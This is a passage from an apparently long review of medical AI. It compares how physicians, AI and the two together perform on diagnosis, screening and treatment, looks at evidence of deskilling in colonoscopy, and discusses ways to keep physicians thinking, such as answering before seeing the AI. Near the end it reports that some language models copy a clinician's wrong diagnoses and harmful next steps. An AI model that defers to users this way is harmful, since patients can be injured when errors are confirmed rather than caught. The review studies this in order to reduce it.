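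The scoring may have overstated the AI's benefit because it gave credit for right answers but didn't penalize wrong ones. Longer answers also tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the benefit to 3.7 points. Separately, 7.7% of responses from physicians with GPT-4 were rated as potentially causing severe harm, almost the same as the 7.5% from physicians without it.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists a third trial, which gave 20 physicians 302 difficult published cases and a specialised Google model. The table compares these three trials with Roser's. Their measures differ, so figures are comparable only within a row.

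| Task | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning on vignettes (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment and follow-up decisions (*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Correct diagnosis among the top ten, difficult published cases (*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
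| Barrett's esophagus videos (Roser and colleagues) | 68.7% | 74.5% | 85.1% |

Research outside medicine shows the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the studies that also tested the AI alone, the combination was about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two. The combination did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the researchers warn that this comparison was exploratory and may reflect other differences between the studies.

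One objection is that people in such experiments are usually new to the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to an earlier meta-analysis by the same team, argues that human–AI combinations would do better if people had a chance to learn. That is plausible where feedback is quick and clear. But the physicians whom Vinas and colleagues tested didn't work out that the AI's labels were meaningless, even after immediate feedback on 60 patients.

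### Newer models on the same cases

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) also ran o1-preview on both of Goh's sets of cases in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the published version of the Boston emergency-department study. On the treatment cases, its median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4, 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 34% for physicians without it. On the diagnostic cases, it scored 97%, but GPT-4 had already scored 92%, which left little room to improve. With only six diagnostic cases, o1-preview's lead over physicians was not statistically significant.

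If physicians using o1-preview had matched it on the treatment cases, they would have more than doubled their scores. The study tested the model alone, so it doesn't show whether physicians would have matched it. A physician might also find it harder to improve on an AI that scores 89% than on one that scores 42%.

In the emergency department, the model's lead over two physicians shrank as more information came in. At triage, it was 12 percentage points ahead of one physician and 17 ahead of the other. By the time patients were admitted, it identified 82% of diagnoses and the physicians 79% and 70%. On a separate set of teaching cases, the model showed no significant advantage in listing the dangerous diagnoses that a physician must not miss.

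AI also outperformed physicians in other comparisons on *Nature Medicine*'s list. In a simulated emergency department built from real records, OpenAI models from 2024 reached 87.8% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 78.1% for physicians. In consultations with actors playing patients, graders judged 95% of a Google system's first-visit treatment plans appropriate, compared with 72% of the physicians' plans. These consultations took place by text chat, which the physicians were not used to. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that, among 461 real patients, an AI at the Cedars-Sinai hospital system made an optimal treatment recommendation in 77.1% of cases and physicians did so in 67.1%.

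Nearly all of these models are at least a year and a half old, so current ones would probably do better. Most of the comparisons are still between an AI and a physician, and very few include a physician working with an equally recent AI. One that does, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found no significant difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone, but it was too small to rule out a large difference in either direction.

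### A division of labour that worked

In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The largest trial in this field randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI. It did not have physicians review an AI's conclusions. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

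The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, and the AI mainly determined which ones a second radiologist read.

Screening with AI found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), 29% more than the 262 (5.0 per 1,000) found with standard reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI screening found more cancers without noticeably more false alarms. A 2023 interim analysis had already shown 44% fewer readings with AI, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

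The trial mainly tested whether the radiologists would miss more cancers when they did so many fewer readings. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings, over the following two years. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41), though news reports described it as a 12% reduction. The trial was designed to show that the AI group did not do much worse, and it succeeded. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a rate up to 20% higher, and the confidence interval ruled out an increase of more than 18%.

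Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase. The trial calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers, so finding more slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble would also raise it. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared within two years. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of them were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. Later screening rounds should make it clearer whether there is one.

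The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of marking them. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and all used the same AI system and type of mammography machine. Still, the trial is much better evidence than any vignette study because it followed real patients long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed.

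### The case for leaving some decisions to AI

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026, follows the formula's logic to its conclusion. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that on tasks that consist of thinking, AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI. They list taking a history, making a diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect that by 2030 AI will be ready to do some of this work unsupervised.

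In an essay, Neal Khosla, Vinod Khosla and two co-authors argue that once an AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a physician who reviews its work will introduce more errors than they correct. They rely partly on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combining people with AI helped where the people were better and hurt where the AI was better. Medical Economics reports that at least 20 of these experiments were in medicine, and that the essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did not outperform AI alone. The essay also predicts that the gap will widen as AI improves and physicians lose skill. Both Khoslas have a financial interest in the conclusion, because Neal runs Curai Health, an AI healthcare company, and Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI.

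The American Medical Association disagreed. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them. That is a fair point about what patients want, but unlike other replies, it doesn't answer the argument about accuracy.

Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, argues that better diagnoses and plans don't necessarily make patients healthier. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics where an LLM improved clinicians' documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't change how often treatment failed. This is a good reason to demand trials that measure patient outcomes, but a weaker argument for keeping the physician, because the trial found that clinicians working with the AI didn't reduce treatment failures.

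An AI's average accuracy can also hide much worse accuracy for some groups of patients. Suppose an AI is right for 89% of patients in a minority that makes up a tenth of the total, and for 99% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 98%, so the ratio required by the formula is 49. For the minority alone, the required ratio is about eight, which a good physician might achieve. The Boston researchers acknowledge that performance may vary with patient characteristics they did not study, and the Swedish trial did not record race or ethnicity. In principle, this is an argument for having a physician check only the patients for whom the AI is less accurate, but someone first has to identify them.

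A second reader helps only if they make different mistakes from the first. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 2,100 vignettes, mixed groups of physicians and AI models beat groups of either kind, and humans often knew the answer when the models failed. But the study simulated these groups by combining separate diagnoses, so no physician saw the AI's answer and was swayed by it. The models were also from the GPT-4 generation. In mammography, people and AI seem to make more of the same mistakes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that an AI gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, many of which were probably not visible at the time. If physicians and AI miss the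 same cancers, the case for a physician's check is weaker, but removing the physician doesn't solve the problem.

Outages are a practical objection to leaving a task entirely to AI. The hospital needs another way to do the task when the system fails, and it can't hire experienced physicians for just an afternoon. Tanner quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health, who told a conference in New York, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." But paying physicians to review every answer is an expensive way to prepare for outages, and it works only if reviewing keeps them able to do the task alone.

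The most serious objection is that nobody may notice the AI's errors. When a physician and an AI disagree, the hospital knows that one of them is wrong. If the AI alone clears a patient who is ill, the patient goes home and the hospital may never hear about it. Researchers in Sweden could count missed cancers because they followed the women for two years, but most hospitals have no comparable follow-up for diagnoses missed in the emergency department. A hospital could instead have physicians judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers. This would reveal the AI's error rate without giving physicians the chance to make the results worse in the other cases.

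### Which decisions suit which arrangement

The case for AI alone is strongest for narrow decisions where the AI has all the relevant information and errors become apparent. AMA's *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component* describes one example already in use, IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in a primary care clinic and was the first AI that US regulators cleared to make a diagnosis without a specialist's review. Adjusting insulin is another good candidate, because blood sugar readings quickly show whether the dose is right. In a 2023 randomized trial that the *JAMA* essay cites, patients with type 2 diabetes reached their best dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI and in more than 56 days with standard care.

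The case for a physician's check is stronger when the decision depends on an examination or on what the patient wants, or when hardly anyone has tested the AI on similar patients. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated written explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. An estimated 85% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised received one of the top ratings for medical validity, compared with 65% of explanations by physicians alone and 53% by AI alone. Revising a draft suits physicians better than approving a verdict because they can keep what is good and add what the AI left out.

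The essay's argument is most likely to prove right first for diagnosis from a complete written record, because the AI is already ahead and the physician has no extra information. Emergency care is different because someone has to decide what goes into that record and what to do before it is complete. Treatment decisions are harder to judge. The best systems score well, but *Nature Medicine*'s list also includes a test of 31 LLMs on real requests for specialist advice, in which the recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases.

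For image reading, Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and physicians read the rest, seeing the AI's reading only when they are unsure. In his study, AI help was most useful when the physician was uncertain and the AI was confident, and AI advice made performance worse when the AI was uncertain. The proposal depends on the AI's confident readings being right, including for patients unlike those in its training data. A hospital would have to test this on its own patients before its physicians stopped checking those readings.

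## Do physicians lose skill when AI does part of the work?

Physicians who check an AI's answers, or take over when it fails, have to be able to do the task without it. Colonoscopy is a good test of whether they still can after working with AI, because endoscopists repeat the same task thousands of times and have a standard measure of how well they do it. That measure is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopist has a higher ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Researchers in Poland, Norway and Japan have measured how well endoscopists detect adenomas unaided after they start working with AI. Detection fell sharply in Poland but held up in Norway and Japan.

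### The drop in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used records from four Polish centres that installed a detection aid in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived with AI-free colonoscopies from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre, when the endoscopists were getting used to the software. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

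Their unaided ADR fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds ratio for finding an adenoma was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), where 1 would mean no change. A commentary quoted by Scimex called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. In a later reply to letters, the researchers more cautiously called their work hypothesis-generating.

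They had reason to be cautious, because the software wasn't the only change that winter. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity for diagnostic patients on their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that a heavier workload, rather than the AI, may have lowered detection. But the study didn't count the screening colonoscopies that had stopped, so the endoscopists' total workload may have risen much less than their diagnostic workload did.

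A change in the patients seems at least as likely an explanation. The later patients were younger (median age 59, down from 62), and younger people have fewer adenomas. The later group also included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and the researchers argue that this should have raised the ADR. The statistical model accounted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, but it couldn't account for other ways the waiting-list patients differed, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in more than a third of cases. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some of this confounding probably remains. She also points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out.

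Detection rates fell most where they had been highest. Two centres started at 29.4% and 39.7% and fell by 8.4 and 12.1 percentage points, while the two that started at about 22% fell by roughly 1 and 4 points. Rates fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. Skilled endoscopists may have more skill to lose. But an unusually good three months is also likely to be followed by a more ordinary three months, even without AI. The study had no comparison group of similar centres that did not introduce AI, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

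### Testing the deskilling explanation

The ADR was also lower when the AI was on (25.3%) than it had been at the same centres before they had the software (28.4%), although that difference could be due to chance. A randomized trial had found that this device raised ADR by about a fifth. If the endoscopists had kept their old skill and gained that much from the AI, their ADR would have been about 34%.

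This is hard to reconcile with endoscopists becoming careless only on AI-free days, because their ADR on AI days should then have stayed at 28.4% or risen. Two other explanations fit better: their underlying detection rate may have fallen to 22.4%, with the AI making up part of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the ADR on both kinds of day.

Advanced adenomas are those that are large or look more dangerous under the microscope. The endoscopists found 0.062 of these per colonoscopy before AI was introduced and 0.063 afterwards. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. If the later patients had been healthier, advanced adenomas should have become rarer too, so these numbers count slightly against the patient-mix explanation. They also suggest that any extra misses were mostly small growths, which are the easiest to overlook and the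 least likely to become cancer. Neither inference is strong, because the confidence interval includes both a fall and a rise of about half in the rate of advanced adenomas.

The researchers suggest that deskilling could explain part of AI's success in randomized trials, because if endoscopists in those trials got worse at working without AI, the AI would look better by comparison. Their own data offer little support for this. If AI had sharply reduced unaided detection in Poland, the ADR should have been much higher with AI than without it. The difference over the same months was only 2.9 points, which could easily be chance, compared with an average of 8.1 points in 20 randomized trials.

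### No lasting change in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) planned their comparison in advance. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, while they used it, and after they removed it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than the ADR. A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, so endoscopists can record one without waiting for a laboratory to determine whether it is an adenoma.

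The six experienced endoscopists, who had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). This ratio accounts for differences between endoscopists but not between patients.

The seven less experienced endoscopists' detection rate rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, then fell to 36.3% without it. More than half of the gain appeared to last, mostly because the endoscopists who had found the most polyps from the start did most of the procedures in the last phase, while one of the others did only 14. If each endoscopist had repeated their first-phase rate, the last-phase rate would have been 35.8%. After the researchers adjusted for who did the procedures, the odds ratio was 1.03, so there was no sign of lasting improvement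 or loss.

The AI didn't help the experienced endoscopists even while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have disliked it, and mention complaints about the alert sound and the false markings. An endoscopist who ignores the AI's markings is unlikely to become dependent on them. We may therefore learn little from the Norwegian result about experienced physicians who do rely on their AI.

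It also doesn't rule out a modest loss. The Polish and Norwegian confidence intervals overlap between odds ratios of 0.76 and 0.89. With a starting detection rate of about 28%, both studies are therefore compatible with a loss of roughly two to five percentage points. If the true effect were the same in both countries, a difference at least as large as the one between the observed odds ratios of 0.69 and 0.93 would arise by chance about 7% of the time. That calculation treats the two measures of detection as equivalent, although they differ slightly.

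### Three years of mixed use in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed detection aids in half of its endoscopy rooms and split patients equally between the rooms with and without AI. The researchers analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that the two groups were similar. They tracked detection with a running total, updated after each colonoscopy, that rises when the endoscopist is finding adenomas more often than expected and falls when they are finding them less often. A steady decline in skill would gradually turn the total downwards.

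ADR did not decline in the rooms without AI. Endoscopists whose ADR was at least 25% before the AI arrived improved further, and those below 25% showed no significant change. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that endoscopists can improve over three years for many reasons. Ordinary learning could have hidden a small loss caused by the AI. The study had no comparison group that never used AI, so it could not show how much improvement to expect without it.

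Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also point out that the reported rate of invasive cancer in the Japanese data was 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it, and that larger adenomas were more common without AI. They suggest that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that there were few cancers (31 and 16) and that growths this big are easy to see without AI. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching did not account for.

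The percentages also don't match the patient counts. With 2,356 patients in each group, 31 cancers would be 1.3%, not 1.8%. The figures may be shares of all growths found rather than of patients, in which case they would fall automatically when the AI helped endoscopists find more small growths. The overall detection rate for advanced growths was 4.1% in one group and 4.7% in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Either way, the endoscopists working without AI found at least as many serious growths as those working with it, so nothing here suggests that they had lost the ability to find them.

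### Why the results may differ

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Retrospective, three months before and after | Prospective, three phases | Prospective, three years |
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | All except novices |
| AI when researchers measured unaided detection | Still in use on other days | Taken away | Still in use in other rooms |
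| Measure | ADR | Polyps of 5 mm or more | ADR, as a running total |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% (experienced) | Did not decline |

Pedersen and colleagues think timing explains the difference. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped, so any bad effect may have had time to fade. That is plausible, but the Japanese endoscopists also switched between AI and no AI for three years, and their unaided detection didn't decline, so switching can't be the whole explanation.

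The difference in what the studies measured may matter more. If the Polish endoscopists mainly missed small adenomas, the same loss would barely have shown up in Norway, where the measure excluded polyps under 5 mm. The Norwegian measure is arguably more relevant to patients, since larger polyps are more dangerous, but it is less sensitive to a decline in how carefully endoscopists look.

In a published letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that its adenoma detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are hard to see and can also lead to cancer. Budzyń's group agreed that the loss might be greater for these lesions. The Norwegian measure included serrated growths of 5 mm or more and showed no significant loss, but the researchers didn't report results for those growths separately.

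The Norwegian endoscopists had also agreed to take part and knew the protocol, so they may have searched harder because they knew their results would be compared. The Polish researchers compared results afterwards, using existing records. A drop in effort could therefore have shown up only in the Polish results, while a loss of ability should have shown up in both.

The Polish study is the outlier and has the weakest design. A general loss of six points among experienced endoscopists looks unlikely on this evidence, but a loss of two or three points would be easy to miss in studies of this size. Results for individual endoscopists are even less informative. One experienced Norwegian endoscopist's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, with more than 200 procedures in each phase, and even that drop could be chance.

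### Lost ability or less effort

Even if the AI did cause the drop in Poland, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They may still recognise a flat adenoma immediately but, having got used to the software pointing things out, no longer search every fold. An endoscopist who had lost the ability to recognise the adenoma would miss it however carefully they looked.

Reduced effort seems a better explanation than lost skill for a change within three months. After the AI arrived, the Polish endoscopists still did 648 colonoscopies without it, compared with 795 over a similar period before. They were getting most of their usual practice, so their skills had little chance to fade from disuse. Osmani similarly asks whether clinicians with 27 years' experience could really lose skill so quickly or were just changing their habits.

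Experiments also show that people can do worse without AI even when they can't have lost any ability. *Borrowed or kept?* tested this with a writing task. Twenty minutes after a single session, participants who had been told to adopt the AI's output reasoned worse without it than people who had never used it. One session is too short to lose the ability to reason, so they had probably thought less about the subject or got used to letting the AI do the work.

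Two experiments also suggest that people search less when they expect help. Levartovsky and Kopylov cite one by Troya and colleagues, in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when a detection aid was on. Budzyń and colleagues cite another, in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support. Neither experiment tested whether people still search less on days when they know they will have no help.

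In another letter, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably spots growths, endoscopists may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this isn't harmful as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong. But if the Polish endoscopists had redirected their effort this way, some other result should have improved. Detection on AI days didn't exceed the old unaided rate, and the number of advanced adenomas stayed the same. The endoscopists may have got better at something nobody measured, but the published results show no sign of it.

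Researchers could tell lost ability from reduced effort by testing endoscopists on recorded colonoscopies in which experts have marked every growth. People usually try hard in a test, so a fall in scores after months of AI use would point to lost ability. If scores held steady while detection in real patients fell, reduced effort would be the likelier cause. Researchers could also review recordings of real procedures for missed adenomas. A missed adenoma that was in plain view for several seconds points to a failure of attention or recognition, while one that never came into view points to hurried or careless technique. Shorter withdrawal times would also suggest less effort.

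The speed of recovery can also help distinguish reduced care from lost ability. Endoscopists who have become less careful should improve within days of learning that their detection has dropped, but lost ability comes back only with practice. Lost ability should also get worse over years of AI use and be greatest in physicians who rarely work unaided. The Norwegian results fit either a drop in effort that ended when the AI was gone or no drop at all, so they can't settle the question.

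### When AI improves unaided skill

AI may also teach physicians something that they keep. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies that each of six newly trained endoscopists in Kraków did after training. Three had trained with the same type of detection aid that the other Polish centres used, and three without AI.

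The endoscopists who had trained with AI had an ADR of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for those who had not. They also found sessile lesions in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%, and spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of the procedures. The researchers think that frequent alerts during training taught them to look more thoroughly, which would be the opposite of what some people fear in Poland.

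The study's weakness is that only three people trained each way. The confidence interval for the ADR difference, 2.9 to 7.6 points, is based on 6,000 patients, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the three AI-trained endoscopists would have been better anyway. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36%, so one gifted trainee could account for most of the difference. The study does show that people can train with AI and still be able to work without it, which is relevant to the fear of never-skilling.

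### Other specialties

Outside colonoscopy, many people worry about deskilling but few studies have measured it. Of the 22 papers in the systematic review by Natali and colleagues, the three on radiology were interview studies, the only one on cardiology was an opinion piece, and the only one on pathology was a conceptual review. None of these can show whether physicians read scans, heart tracings or tissue slides worse after using AI.

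Studies of how physicians perform with AI can't show whether they lose skill. Clinicians who accept a computer's wrong reading of a heart tracing show automation bias, but they might still read the same tracing correctly on their own. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight radiology residents scored lung damage on 150 chest X-rays without AI, with AI on request and with AI built into the process. Comparing those conditions shows what the AI adds while it is available. To find out what residents keep or lose, researchers would have to compare their unaided readings before and after a long period of AI use.

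*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, states that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in their field and that the concern comes from other kinds of imaging and from research on automation. *Augmentation or erosion?* bases its account of skill loss on the Polish study alone and concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are. That conclusion is fair, but the review's picture of colonoscopy is one-sided because it didn't appraise the Norwegian or Japanese study in detail, although both had appeared before its last search in August 2026.

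Surveys mostly record what people expect to happen. In *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, respondents worried that emergency physicians who give advice remotely would become lazy, lose their intuition and feel helpless if the system failed. Some worried that too many wrong suggestions would distract them. An international survey, *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, asked lung specialists how they perceive the risk of deskilling and what might reduce it. Its introduction describes deskilling as something researchers have "systematically examined", but they have examined the discussion about deskilling far more systematically than skill itself.

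These fears may be right. But people are bad at noticing their own gradual decline, so a physician's confidence that it isn't happening is also weak evidence. In the AMA survey, physicians worried much more about trainees' skills than their own, but this doesn't establish which group is at greater risk.

### The accountants who forgot

The clearest account of people losing a professional skill to software comes from accounting. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. For seven years, its accountants had used a program that automated the management of clients' fixed assets. The program calculated depreciation, including the differences between a client's accounts and its tax reporting. The rules are complicated, and accountants learn them mostly through practice.

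The firm then dropped the program to simplify its computer systems. Three experienced accountants told the researchers they were struggling to do the work by hand, and the firm's staff had to relearn it on the job, which was laborious. The researchers came across the problem by accident while studying automation more generally. In all, they conducted 25 interviews with 16 people.

In the study, the accountants stopped following each step and checked the results less closely because the software was reliable. One recalled checking the figures only roughly and mostly trusting them. As the accountants checked less, they understood less, which made them depend on the software even more. Staff and managers may not notice this while the software is working. Afterwards, one accountant said that verifying tax figures in a spreadsheet was painstaking but had made the whole process clearer.

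The study covers a single firm and relies on people's memories, and nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after. Still, the accountants had to relearn a task, which is stronger evidence of lost ability than a dip in detection over three months.

The accountants' program did the calculation for them for years, whereas an endoscopist with a detection aid still steers the camera and looks at the bowel in every procedure. A closer medical equivalent would be a physician who for years lets an LLM write every list of possible diagnoses and only reads the result. None of the colonoscopy studies tested that kind of handover, and even the longest lasted only about half as long as the accountants' seven years.

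## How can work with AI be arranged so that physicians keep thinking?

Training alone doesn't stop physicians from accepting wrong advice. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training still scored well below their colleagues when ChatGPT's advice was flawed. A hospital can also change whether the physician or the AI answers first, what the AI puts on the screen, when the software interrupts and how many cases a physician has to handle. A good arrangement helps physicians reject wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, and is quick enough that they keep using it.

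### Who answers first

Commit-first makes physicians think about the case before they see the AI's answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it also produces better answers. They recruited 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and reused the six vignettes and the scoring from Goh's GPT-4 trial.

In one group, 27 physicians pasted each case into a customised version of GPT-4 and saw its diagnoses before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then pasted in the case with their answers and decided whether to revise them. For both groups, the software could also compare the physician's diagnoses with its own and criticise each one.

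Physicians who saw the AI's output first averaged 85% accuracy, and those who committed to their own answer first averaged 82%. The difference could be due to chance, but committing first is unlikely to be much more accurate (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in its favour to 7.6 points against it). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

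Both groups beat the 75% that physicians scored without AI. But that baseline comes from the commit-first group's initial answers, so some of that group's improvement may come from looking at each case twice. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%. After seeing its output, the commit-first physicians improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

GPT-4 may have weakened commit-first by copying the physicians' diagnoses. The researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently, but it had access to the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of commit-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. Physicians may take the AI's repetition of their own diagnoses as confirmation.

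Lopez, Everett and colleagues measured this copying in 21 versions of eight models, using 61 published cases (*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, 2026). When a clinician's notes left out the right diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to list it than when they worked alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the next steps in the notes that reviewers thought could lead to a patient's death, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%.

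Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the lost accuracy in the three newer models on which researchers tried it. A simpler solution is for the software to store the physician's answer, give the model only the case, and then compare the two answers. This version of commit-first might do better, but Everett's trial didn't test it.

### Is commit-first worth having for skill?

Commit-first may still be worthwhile because writing a list of diagnoses before seeing the AI's list exercises the skill a physician needs to check it. A physician who only reads the AI's list gets as little practice as Bainbridge's operators did. Everett's physicians took part for an hour, so their results can't show whether commit-first preserves skill over months or years.

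It also produces a record of what physicians can do before they see the AI's answer, such as Everett's 75% baseline. The record may understate their ability, because physicians who know that the AI will answer next may try less hard. A hospital would notice this only if it compared the first answers with results from work without any AI.

In the trial, commit-first took modestly longer than AI-first, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631, and the difference could be due to chance. Without the six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds. A physician who sees 20 patients a day would spend about 19 to 31 extra minutes. Using commit-first for a random fifth of patients would add four to six minutes a day and still provide some practice and a regular record.

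Patients may also prefer that physicians form their own judgment before consulting AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about medical consultations were wary of physicians who used diagnostic AI, but this aversion disappeared when the physician assessed the case independently first.

### Warning lights

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, published in June 2026, Qazi's group tried to make physicians more suspicious of wrong AI recommendations. They gave six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 to 72 physicians trained to use AI, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians, the control group, saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a traffic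 light for each recommendation.

According to the registry entry for the *Behavioral Nudges* trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings to set the color of the light. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three ratings were 100%, and orange otherwise. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy was 90% and the models gave ratings of 95%, 95% and 70%, the average would be about 87% and the light would be red.

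Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's first trial, flawed advice had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points, so the cues may undo roughly half of that drop, although the two trials used different models and physicians. The physicians saw both cues together, so the result doesn't show whether the accuracy notice added to the light's effect.

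The higher scores also don't show that physicians were thinking harder. The physicians may have relied on a second automated signal, which fails when the models share an error. One of the three models rating ChatGPT-5.1's advice was GPT-5.1 itself, but the researchers had written the errors into the advice, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. A model is more likely to rate its own mistakes as correct, and other models trained on similar text may rate them as correct too.

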